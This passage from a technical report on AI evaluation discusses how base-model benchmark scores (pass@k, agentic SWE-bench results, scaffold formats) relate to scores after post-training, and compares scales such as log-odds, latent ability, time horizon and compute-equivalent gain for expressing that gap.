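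Other counterexamples give the RL model more than one attempt, so they show that RL widened the set of problems it could solve, but not that pass@1 exceeded the ceiling. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications for programs, an RL model scored 88.2% with eight attempts, while the fine-tuned model it started from scored 85.7% with 256. After RL, the model could solve 33 new problems and could no longer solve one. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions by searching documents did better with two attempts after RL than with 16 before it. Sixteen is few, though, and the starting model might have caught up with more attempts.

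The ceiling also depends on the training method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the objective that RL optimises, and its model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO version solved. Training on a stronger model's reasoning can add much more. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model at every k they tested. Cai and colleagues used far less help. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned on solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the model's limit, then ran RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. If a developer plans to train on another model's solutions, base pass@k gives no firm limit, because the new information comes from outside the checkpoint.

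### Lucky guesses and unsolved problems

At high k, a model can get credit without solving anything. On a four-option test, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A parser or grader that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000 has the same effect.

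To see how much guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the hard problems they could judge, the base model had valid solutions to five of six and the RL model to four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain their result, but the AIME sample is very small. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because a random program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

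Lucky guesses in repeated sampling raise the estimated ceiling on a model's capability. Overestimating is safer when setting a limit on dangerous capabilities, but it can also make a weak checkpoint look as promising as a strong one.

The opposite error is to treat a problem with no successes as impossible. Wu and colleagues give the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes:

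u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a checkpoint fails a problem in all 256 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1.2%. After 8,192 failed attempts with no successes, the bound is 0.04%. A problem that a checkpoint fails 256 times could therefore still yield several successes over thousands of attempts during RL, and training could then reinforce them.

If a reasoning test has reliable grading and the recipe doesn't include solutions from a stronger model, an analyst can report the base model's fairly measured pass@1 and its pass@k at a fixed k as a rough range for the finished model's score. The 7B model's range on Omni-MATH would have been 10% to 69%. Narrowing the range requires data from earlier checkpoints, which could show whether the difference between the two scores, called sampling lift, predicts the gain.

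Even this rough range does not hold for long tasks that use tools. Yu and colleagues report that on agentic coding tasks, base models typically have a pass@k of zero even when k is very large, while post-trained versions of the same models solve many of the tasks.

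## Why base models score near zero on agentic tasks, and how far post-training lifts them

Extra attempts help little on agentic tasks because a base model can fail long before it reaches the hard part. Repairing the date function might take thirty commands, and a base model may break the required format on any one of them.

### How format errors multiply

Suppose a task takes 30 tool calls, a single invalid call ruins the run, and each call is independently valid with probability *v*. The share of runs without an invalid call is *v*³⁰, which is about 0.1% when *v* is 80% and about 40% when *v* is 97%. Both values of *v* are realistic, since Qin and colleagues measured almost exactly these rates at two successive stages of pretraining their model.

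Let *q* be the chance that the model repairs the function when all its calls are valid, so that pass@1 is *v*³⁰*q*. Two checkpoints with *q* at 30% and 60% would score 12% and 24% at 97% validity, and a test with 500 tasks would easily show the difference. At 80% validity, they would solve an average of 0.2 and 0.4 tasks out of 500, so both would probably score zero. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch so close to the bottom of the scale that the test hides a twofold difference in skill.

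Real scaffolds let models retry after some errors. When mini-swe-agent receives a badly formatted reply, it adds an error message to the conversation and continues (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). If a scaffold allows three independent attempts at each call, the chance of a valid call rises from 80% to 99.2%, and 79% of the 30-call runs would have no failed call. But a base model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a malformed call becomes part of the text the model has to continue, which makes another one more likely.

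Yu and colleagues recorded what base models write when they fail to produce a valid tool call. Each model took over a run that a stronger model had begun, with a prompt that ended in a label announcing a tool call. One checkpoint continued in ordinary prose 48% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it also made up the tool's result or the user's next message, which is a reasonable way to continue a transcript but useless for operating a tool. When they added an instruction to make exactly one edit, 79% of the outputs that still failed just repeated the instruction.

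Giving the model the opening characters of the call helped more. In a small test on eight unfinished runs, this raised the share of readable calls from 27% to 50% and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Asking for a short plan before the call lowered the share of readable calls from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more text to continue.

Small base models can fail at even a single function call. The four models that Rank and colleagues used averaged 1.5% on a benchmark that requires one call with exact argument values. Replacing the chat format with a plain prompt and worked examples raised this only to 1.7%, although the same change more than doubled the models' scores on school mathematics. A near-zero score can nevertheless rise a lot with very little compute. The best AI agent in the study trained the same base models for this one test and reached an average of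 75.9% in ten hours on one GPU. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 85.0%.

### What zero successes can show

Yu and colleagues also ran six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the bug report with no help from a stronger model. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests that will grade its change.

| Model | Base checkpoint | Post-trained version |
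|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

By the formula for *n* failures and no successes, zero successes in 500 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the average success rate. This bound is tight, but it applies only to the scaffold, prompt and limits used in that test. It also bounds only the average, so a checkpoint that attempted each task once could have had a 20% chance of solving a particular task and still failed it. The 500 failures may also share a single cause. If a model never closes a tool call properly, 500 failures reveal no more about its coding ability than one does.

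Five checkpoints with indistinguishable base scores differed by up to 42 points after post-training. Part of that spread comes from the developers' different recipes and scaffolds, but Yu and colleagues also gave Nemotron-Nano and Nemotron-Super the same supervised fine-tuning and tested them in the same scaffold. Nano reached 28.5% and Super 53.1%, so the base models must have differed in ways that their scores of zero did not reflect.

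The score of the one checkpoint above the floor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is also misleading, because the model ranked first of the six as a base model but fourth after post-training. Yu and colleagues think its 20.2% more plausibly reflects familiarity with agent transcripts than better coding. GPT-4's base model scored 5% on METR's tasks with a demonstration in the prompt, which is also close enough to zero for small differences in format to matter.

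Flaws in the benchmark affect the scores of post-trained models more than the near-zero scores of base models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of these had tests that reject correct fixes. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that scores 80% may have little room left to improve.

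OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. A base model could have memorised the same repairs in pretraining but be unable to submit them through a scaffold. Post-training would then let the model use the memorised answers along with any real skill, so the gap between base and post-trained scores would be larger on this benchmark than on new tasks.

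### A scaffold that a base model can continue

If format causes most of the zeros, a scaffold that suits base models should remove them. *APTBench* (2025) judged that the nature of pretraining ruled out most existing end-to-end agent benchmarks. A year later, Qin and colleagues, most of whom had worked on *APTBench*, ran such benchmarks on unfinished models using a method they call ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). ASAP leaves the model's weights as they are and changes an ordinary scaffold in three ways.

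The first is the format of the transcript. ASAP has no chat template or system prompt. Each step looks like part of a technical log, with a Markdown heading above the model's reasoning and XML tags around its command. When the model closes the command, the scaffold stops it so that it can't invent the result, then runs the command and appends the real output between another pair of tags.

The scaffold also starts each run with three steps that an instruction-tuned model took on the same task. Every base model gets the same three steps and continues from the fourth.

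Finally, the scaffold helps once with each of two common failures, but it never supplies an edit. If the model submits before editing anything, the scaffold rejects the submission with a message that at least one source file needs a change. If the model repeats a command without making progress, the scaffold suggests a different approach. If either failure recurs, the run ends.

With these changes, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 34.23% of SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold SWE-agent and 39.23% in OpenHands, compared with 20.2% in Yu and colleagues' test. None of the six base models that Qin and colleagues tried scored zero, although two stayed between 4% and 8%. Scores still depended on the scaffold. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.85% in SWE-agent and 32.95% in OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did better in SWE-agent.

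Looking up answers online explains almost none of this. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs and found attempts to use the network in 0.6% and apparent attempts to find the official repair in 0.07%.

However, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only base model that both teams ran on whole tasks, and it was the one checkpoint that had already scored above zero. Neither study shows what ASAP would do for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the Nemotron models. ASAP may raise their scores just as much, or it may work best on models whose pretraining included agent transcripts.

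The transcript format accounts for a large part of the improvement. Qin and colleagues compared four formats on 100 of the tasks, with three runs per task.

| Transcript format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

JSON requires the model to place every bracket, quotation mark and comma correctly, including in its reasoning. Markdown lets the model reason in free text but does not clearly mark where a command ends. The combination keeps the reasoning in free text and puts clear boundaries around the output that the scaffold has to read.

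These results already make it hard to choose a multiplier. The post-trained versions of Qwen and MiMo scored 49.40% and 74.00% in SWE-agent. Dividing these by the JSON scores gives multipliers of 11.4 for Qwen and 5.0 for MiMo, while dividing by the scores in the best format gives 1.5 and 1.8. The ratios are rough, because the post-trained scores cover all 500 tasks, but the choice of format changes both their size and which model appears to gain more.

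### How much the borrowed steps help

Starting a base model with three steps from a stronger model gives it some help with the task itself. Qin and colleagues measured this effect by varying the number of provided steps on the same 100 tasks.

| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |

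Both models score well above zero even without borrowed steps, and the prefix adds another 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo. Some of this gain comes from seeing what a step should look like, as with worked examples on an ordinary test. The rest may come from help with navigation. The stronger model's first steps can show how the repository is organised or open a relevant file, such as the date module, which leaves the agent less to find.

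The experiment doesn't separate these effects. A prefix from an unrelated task would, because it would show the format without giving directions. Qin and colleagues did replace the prefixes with new ones from a different model, and no score moved by more than 3 points. So the result doesn't depend on one particular set of prefixes, but both sets could have helped equally with navigation.

They stopped at three steps because longer prefixes began to contain parts of the repair. In one probe, Yu and colleagues replay much more of a successful run, up to the edit that makes the tests pass. From that point, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 68% of 98 runs within eight attempts, although it had solved nothing from the bug report alone. By then, the stronger model has usually found the fault and may have written some of the repair. This is good evidence that the base model can write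 code that completes a repair, but little evidence about whether it could have found the fault itself.

A finished agent gets no borrowed steps, so a base score that includes them makes the gap look smaller. For MiMo, the gap to 74.0% is 36 points from the full ASAP score and 46 points from the smaller test without borrowed steps. An analyst can use either base score if the earlier models used to fit the correction were given the same number of borrowed steps. Fitting the correction on one type of score and applying it to the other would introduce an error of about 10 points.

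### What post-training adds

Qin and colleagues also compared how the base and post-trained versions of two models behave during a task. They warn that the two protocols differ by design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base → post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% → 49.4% | 37.7% → 74.0% |
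| Ran tests | 85.9% → 96.8% | 76.8% → 99.8% |
| Made a valid edit to the source | 70.0% → 79.4% | 62.1% → 96.3% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% → 63.8% | 28.3% → 57.3% |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6% → 52.2% | 26.8% → 89.0% |
| Ended without any change to the code | 22.6% → 13.0% | 34.7% → 1.6% |

The base models already ran tests in most attempts, but after a failed test they made another valid edit less than a third of the time. Post-training roughly doubled that share. The base models also rarely declared themselves finished, though this probably lowered their scores less than it appears from the table. Both solved more tasks than they explicitly submitted, so the scaffold must have graded unsubmitted changes as well.

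Runs that end without a change cannot succeed, which allows a rough division of each model's gain:

pass@1 = share of runs that change the code × share of those changes that are right

For MiMo, the share of runs that produced a repair rose from 65% to 98%, and the share of those repairs that worked rose from 58% to 75%. If only the first share had improved, the score would have risen from 38% to about 57%, more than half of the total gain. For Qwen, the shares rose from 77% to 87% and from 44% to 57%. The same calculation gives a score of only 38%, so most of Qwen's gain came from better repairs. MiMo gained more than twice as many points as Qwen largely because its base version so often kept exploring without writing a repair. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect of producing more repairs, since the runs without one were probably on harder tasks. But an evaluator can count such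 runs on any checkpoint, and a high count suggests that post-training can easily raise the score.

Recovery after failed tests may contribute less than the doubling in the table implies. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes four versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which are the base model and the checkpoints after mid-training, supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning, and reinforcement learning (RL) on bug repair. The researchers fine-tuned all four on the same 5,016 agent runs and checked whether each agent's first completed repair, made before it reran the tests, was correct. Over three passes through SWE-bench Verified, the agent built on the base model had 484 correct first repairs, and the one built on the RL version had 605. Continuing to the end of the run added 94 successes for the base agent and 113 for the RL agent. Later testing and revision supplied only about a sixth of each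 agent's successes, and the RL agent led mainly because more of its first repairs were correct.

In the same experiment, some versions of the model needed far less agent training data than others. The RL version needed about 8 million tokens of agent examples to match the best score that the plain base model reached with about 400 million. The mid-trained version scored below the two more heavily trained versions before seeing any agent examples, but caught up after 200. Its low initial score reflected unfamiliarity with the scaffold, which those examples were enough to remove.

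Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which had scored about 7% in ASAP, each gained about 12 points. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had scored 22% and 34%, gained only about 3. The adapted scaffold had already elicited almost everything this fine-tuning could add to the stronger two. Heavier fine-tuning adds more, though its returns also diminish. Singhal and colleagues, who consider agentic benchmarks unreliable before post-training, fine-tuned one Nemotron base model on 33 billion tokens, and it scored 57.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Tripling the training raised this only to 59.7%.

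The size of the lift therefore depends heavily on how one measures the base and post-trained models. The same Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base weights have scored 20.2%, 34.2% and 39.2%. Post-trained versions scored 37.5% after the light fine-tuning and 61.2% after Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning, while Qwen's own release scored 49.4% in SWE-agent and 69.2% in its public result. The gap between the base model and Qwen's release is 49 points in Yu and colleagues' figures (20.2% to 69.2%) and 15 points in Qin and colleagues' (34.2% to 49.4%).

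### Why no multiplier works at zero

A constant multiplier would predict that all five checkpoints that scored zero would still score zero after post-training, but all five scored above zero. Replacing zero with the upper bound of 0.6% doesn't fix the method, because it gives only a minimum multiplier, which is 135 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 65 for Nemotron-Nano.

Even if a base model solved one or two tasks, its multiplier would depend mostly on luck. One solved task out of 500 is a score of 0.2%, which would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro's multiplier at 403. A second success would cut it to about 200.

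Adding a constant to the base score gives a poor estimate of the post-trained score. The five base checkpoints that scored zero gained 66 points on average. Adding 66 points to each model's base score would overestimate Nemotron-Nano by 27 points, underestimate DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 15, and put Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 86% when it actually scored 69.2%.

An evaluator who gets a zero should first try a transcript format that the model can continue and check whether its calls are readable. If the score stays at zero, the evaluator has to estimate the capability from another measurement of the checkpoint, or fine-tune it briefly and test again. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. A checkpoint that scores 0% on a test of autonomous hacking cannot do those tasks in that scaffold, but it may be able to after post-training. On software repair, the same score preceded both Nemotron-Nano's 38.8%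 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 80.6%, so a zero is no reason to expect the lower result.

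## Choosing the scale on which to express the gap

On METR's agent tasks, post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%, and a better scaffold with more compute raised it to 38%. The first gain is about three times the second in percentage points but almost six times in log-odds. An analyst who looks for a constant correction has to say which scale it is constant on, because a gap that stays the same on one scale will usually vary on another.

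### Points, ratios and log-odds

Four scales need only the base score *b* and the post-trained score *p*.

| Scale | Constant correction | Near 0% | Near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | p = b + c | Lifts a score of zero to c | Can exceed 100% |
| Success ratio | p = m × b | Leaves a score of zero at zero | Can exceed 100% |
| Failure ratio | 1 − p = r × (1 − b) | Lifts a score of zero to 1 − r | Never exceeds 100% |
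| Log-odds | ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + d | Adds few points; undefined at exactly 0% | Adds few points; undefined at exactly 100% |

A constant failure ratio would mean that post-training fixes the same share of each base model's failures. A constant shift in log-odds would mean that post-training multiplies every model's odds (successes per failure) by the same factor. Adding 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 5% score to 12.5%, a 50% score to 73%, and a 95% score to 98%.

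The next table shows, on all four scales, the gains that METR measured for GPT-4 and those that Qin and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified.

| Comparison | Scores | Points | Success ratio | Failures removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, post-training | 5% → 30% | +25 | 6.0 | 26% | +2.10 |
| GPT-4, scaffold and compute | 30% → 38% | +8 | 1.3 | 11% | +0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base to post-trained | 34.23% → 49.40% | +15 | 1.4 | 23% | +0.63 |
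| MiMo-V2.5, base to post-trained | 37.70% → 74.00% | +36 | 2.0 | 58% | +1.55 |

MiMo gained more than GPT-4 in points but less in log-odds, so the order of the gains depends on the scale. The scale makes little difference when comparing Qwen and MiMo, which were evaluated on the same test. MiMo's gain is 2.4 times Qwen's in points and 2.5 times in log-odds, so the gap between base and post-trained models is not constant on either scale.

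Changing the scale does not improve the prediction for MiMo either. Applying Qwen's gain by failure ratio or in log-odds predicts 52% or 53%, no closer to the actual 74% than the earlier predictions from a constant and a multiplier. The scales give similar results here because the two base scores are only 3.5 points apart. They differ much more when the base scores are far apart. Applying GPT-4's gain, measured from a base score of 5%, to a base model at 30% predicts 55% in points, 48% by failure ratio, 78% in log-odds and an impossible 180% by success ratio.

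Log-odds keep every prediction between 0% and 100%, but they magnify errors in low base scores. METR's base score of 5% has a margin of error of ±2 points. GPT-4's gain in log-odds was 2.63 if the true base score was 3%, but 1.74 if it was 7%. In percentage points, the same error only changes the gain from 27 to 23.

When the base model scores zero, the gain in log-odds depends on how the analyst avoids taking the logarithm of zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of 500 tasks as a base model and 80.6% after post-training. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the base model's counts, which gives a gain of 8.3. Using the 95% upper bound of 0.6% as the base score instead gives 6.5. The difference of 1.8 is almost as large as the change in GPT-4's score from post-training.

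Even if post-training adds the same amount in log-odds on every task, the change in the log-odds of the average score can vary between benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in how widely their tasks range in difficulty. Suppose a base model succeeds 1% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 25.5%. If post-training adds 2 in log-odds on every task, the two rates rise to 7% and 88% and the average rises to 47.5%, an increase of only 0.97 in log-odds.

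### Adjusting for chance

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing, *g*. Chance-adjusted accuracy moves that floor to zero, as in the estimate of how many MMLU answers Gemma3-1B knew:

a = (s − g)/(1 − g)

Here *s* is the raw score. The adjustment only subtracts and divides by constants, so equal gains in raw points remain equal. A constant correction on this scale means post-training raises the share of questions the model can answer without guessing by a fixed amount.

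Adjusting for chance changes ratios and log-odds much more. OPT-30B's rise on MMLU from 26.1% to 43.2% is a ratio of 1.7 in raw scores but 16.5 after adjustment, and its gain in log-odds grows from 0.77 to 3.07. For LLaMA-65B, which started far above chance at 63.4%, the gain in log-odds grows only from 0.25 to 0.30. Computing log-odds from raw multiple-choice scores treats 0% as the floor, which makes gains from near-chance scores look too small.

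Ratios and log-odds are still unreliable near the floor of the adjusted scale. A model that guesses on every question will score below 25% about half the time, which makes its adjusted score negative and its log-odds undefined. On 200 questions, the standard error of a guessing model's adjusted score is about 4 points, so a base score a few points above chance is too noisy to use in a ratio.

### Latent ability

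An *item-response model* explains test results by a hidden ability and the difficulty of each question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar model to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that is lower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a success rate, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all three together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

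A constant correction adds the same amount Δ to every model's capability. On any one benchmark this adds αΔ to the log-odds, so for a single benchmark the latent scale is log-odds in different units. Its advantage is that it places different benchmarks on a common scale. If a checkpoint scores near 0% on a hard benchmark, an easier one can still locate it on that scale, and the capability estimate isn't capped when an easy benchmark reaches 100%.

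The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that post-training raised the index by 10%. Benchmark scores near 0% or 100% barely separate models, so Epoch calculates a model's index for a domain only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. A base checkpoint could easily fail that requirement for agentic tasks.

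A single number describes the effect of post-training poorly, though it is convenient for comparing model generations. In log-odds, GPT-4 gained 0.02 on its multiple-choice exams and 2.10 on METR's agent tasks. A single Δ could explain both gains only if the slope for the agent tasks were more than 100 times the slope for the exams. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not one number, and found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on an image-based geography test. An analyst using the latent scale should estimate a separate Δ for each kind of task.

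### Time horizon

METR's *time horizon* replaces difficulty with the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness of the decline in success as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability *q* is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β). With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

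A constant correction multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, for example from 5 minutes to 30 and from 20 minutes to 2 hours. If post-training leaves β unchanged, multiplying the horizon by *m* adds β × ln(m) in log-odds on every task. If it changes β, no single factor describes the gain. Suppose post-training raises a model's 50% horizon from 10 minutes to 60 and its β from 0.4 to 0.8. The 50% horizon grows sixfold, but the 80% horizon grows 34-fold, from about 19 seconds to 10.6 minutes.

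This could well happen, because base models fail easy tasks over format errors that have little to do with task length. METR found that failures on easy tasks can distort the fit even for a strong finished model. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the new results were strictly better. The horizon fell because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. A shared slope also keeps the ratio between the horizons of a base model and its tuned version the same at every level of reliability, though it may fit the base model poorly.

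If a checkpoint fails every task, its horizon is below the shortest of them, and any exact figure is an extrapolation. The horizon is also hard to measure when a model solves nearly every task, because too few of the tasks are hard enough for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set.

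Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), so a gain of Δ in capability C multiplies the horizon by roughly e^(3.69Δ). This relationship may not hold for the gap between a checkpoint and its own tuned version, because they fitted it to differences between released models, where both pretraining and post-training had usually changed.

### Compute-equivalent gain

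Training compute offers a unit that does not depend on any one test's scoring. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute F, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
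3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match that second result.
4. Divide F′ by F.

Both models should use their training compute as efficiently as possible. In one of the paper's cases, a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher on a mathematics test, and a better way of training a solution checker added 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better checker raised the score as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

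Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of those they surveyed helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took their numbers from other papers instead of running experiments, so they could often estimate only a lower bound, for example when a small enhanced model beat a much larger plain one. Researchers also tend to choose tests on which their method does well, so the highest figures may not carry over to other tests.

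The compute-equivalent gain depends on the task, even for a single post-training recipe. The case closest to the gap between base and post-trained models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 times for following instructions and more than 130 times on some language benchmarks, but found no gain on many others.

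A constant correction on this scale treats a tuned checkpoint at any point in the run as equivalent to a base model with, say, ten times as much pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that this factor may change with model size. It also becomes meaningless where more pretraining barely changes the score, as is often the case near 0% and 100%. For Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific text, one calculation put the factor at 1.2 million on hard mathematics problems but only 6 on school mathematics. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible. F′ does not exist for tasks that no plain language model could do without tools, which include many of the agentic tasks on which the gap is largest.

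Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) later estimated the gain from reasoning training as a multiple of pretraining compute. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of models, then read off the compute that would match a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, the score of OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting corresponded to about 9 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o. Across the mathematics and science tests and the model pairs Epoch compared, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Claude pairs, training and longer thinking at inference contributed about equally to the gain. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

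These factors leave out part of the gap because the comparison started from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already had ordinary post-training. Epoch also had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from. Ignoring other improvements in pretraining may have made the estimates too low.

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress include gains from better pretraining, so an analyst can't use them as the gain from post-training one checkpoint. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the factor at about 60.

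Conversions from capability to compute are also rough. If capability rises by *k* for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, a gain of Δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(Δ/k). Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.20 for the Llama 2 family and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A gain of 0.30 is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 4.5 for Llama 2 and by 12 for Llama 3.1.

### Which differences depend on the scale

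Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100 km car journey. Increasing the speed by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the car goes from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it goes from 60 to 70 km/h.

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when post-training adds more points to one model's score than to another's. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions support no certain conclusion about an underlying ability. If we know only that the success rate rises with ability, stretching part of the scale can create or remove a difference between gains. Assuming an S-shaped relation, as log-odds do, does not help unless we know its exact form.

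Some interactions remain under every such change of scale. A constant correction on any rising scale keeps models in the same order, because adding the same amount to two numbers can't change which is larger. So if post-training reverses the order of two models, the gap can't be constant on any of these scales. In Yu and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B led DeepSeek-V4-Pro before post-training and trailed it afterwards. No rising scale makes these two models' gaps equal, though a constant might still exist for a single recipe.

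Scaffold effects can also reverse between models. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's base score but lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's, so no choice of scale would make the effect the same for both.

The gaps that Qin and colleagues measured for Qwen and MiMo are less conclusive. Because MiMo led both before and after post-training, some scale could make the two models' gains equal. That scale would have to treat MiMo's lead before post-training (37.70% to 34.23%) as equal to its lead afterward (74.00% to 49.40%), which is seven times larger in both points and log-odds. An analyst would need a reason to believe in such a scale besides wanting the correction to be constant.

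Three models and three stages of training allow a further test, called *double cancellation*. The scores in this table are an example from Loftus, relabelled as stages of training.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The models stay in the same order throughout, yet no scale makes the gains constant. Let P, Q and R stand for the models' base abilities on some hidden scale. Suppose SFT adds u to each of them, and SFT and RL together add v. R after SFT outscores Q after RL, so R + u > Q + v. Q before any post-training outscores P after SFT, so Q > P + u. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives R > P + v, so R's base model should outscore P after RL. But R's base model scores 50%, and P after RL scores 55%. A developer with scores for several checkpoints at each stage can run this check before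 searching for a scale, although a violation of a few points may be due to chance error in the scores.

Loftus's argument limits what one can say about hidden ability. The claim that post-training improved MiMo's coding ability more than Qwen's depends on the choice of scale, although the observation that MiMo gained 36 points and Qwen gained 15 does not. Evaluators want to know the finished model's success rate, so a correction is useful if it predicts that rate accurately for models left out of the fit, whether or not its scale matches any real quantity inside the model.

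### Choosing a scale by purpose

Log-odds are the best starting point for predicting the finished score on one test, after a chance adjustment if the test is multiple choice. They avoid impossible predictions and allow for smaller gains near the ends of the range. The analyst should convert the prediction back to a percentage and compare its errors, in percentage points, with those of a simple correction in points. If all the scores lie between about 30% and 70%, the two methods will usually give similar predictions, and the correction in points is easier to explain.

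Latent ability is a more suitable scale for a long training run in which the early tests become too easy, because it can put results from easier and harder benchmarks on the same scale. The analyst should fit it separately for knowledge, reasoning and agentic tasks.

Time horizon is a suitable scale when a safety threshold concerns the length of task a system can complete on its own. Evaluators should report the slope and the 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon, and should not extrapolate far beyond the tasks tested.

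Compute-equivalent gain is most useful for scheduling evaluations. METR's example framework calls for a test at every doubling of effective compute. A tenfold gain from reasoning training equals 3.3 doublings, so it could move a model past three scheduled tests without any more pretraining. The gain is too uncertain to use for predicting a score, since Epoch's range of 1 to 100 spans from zero to almost seven doublings.

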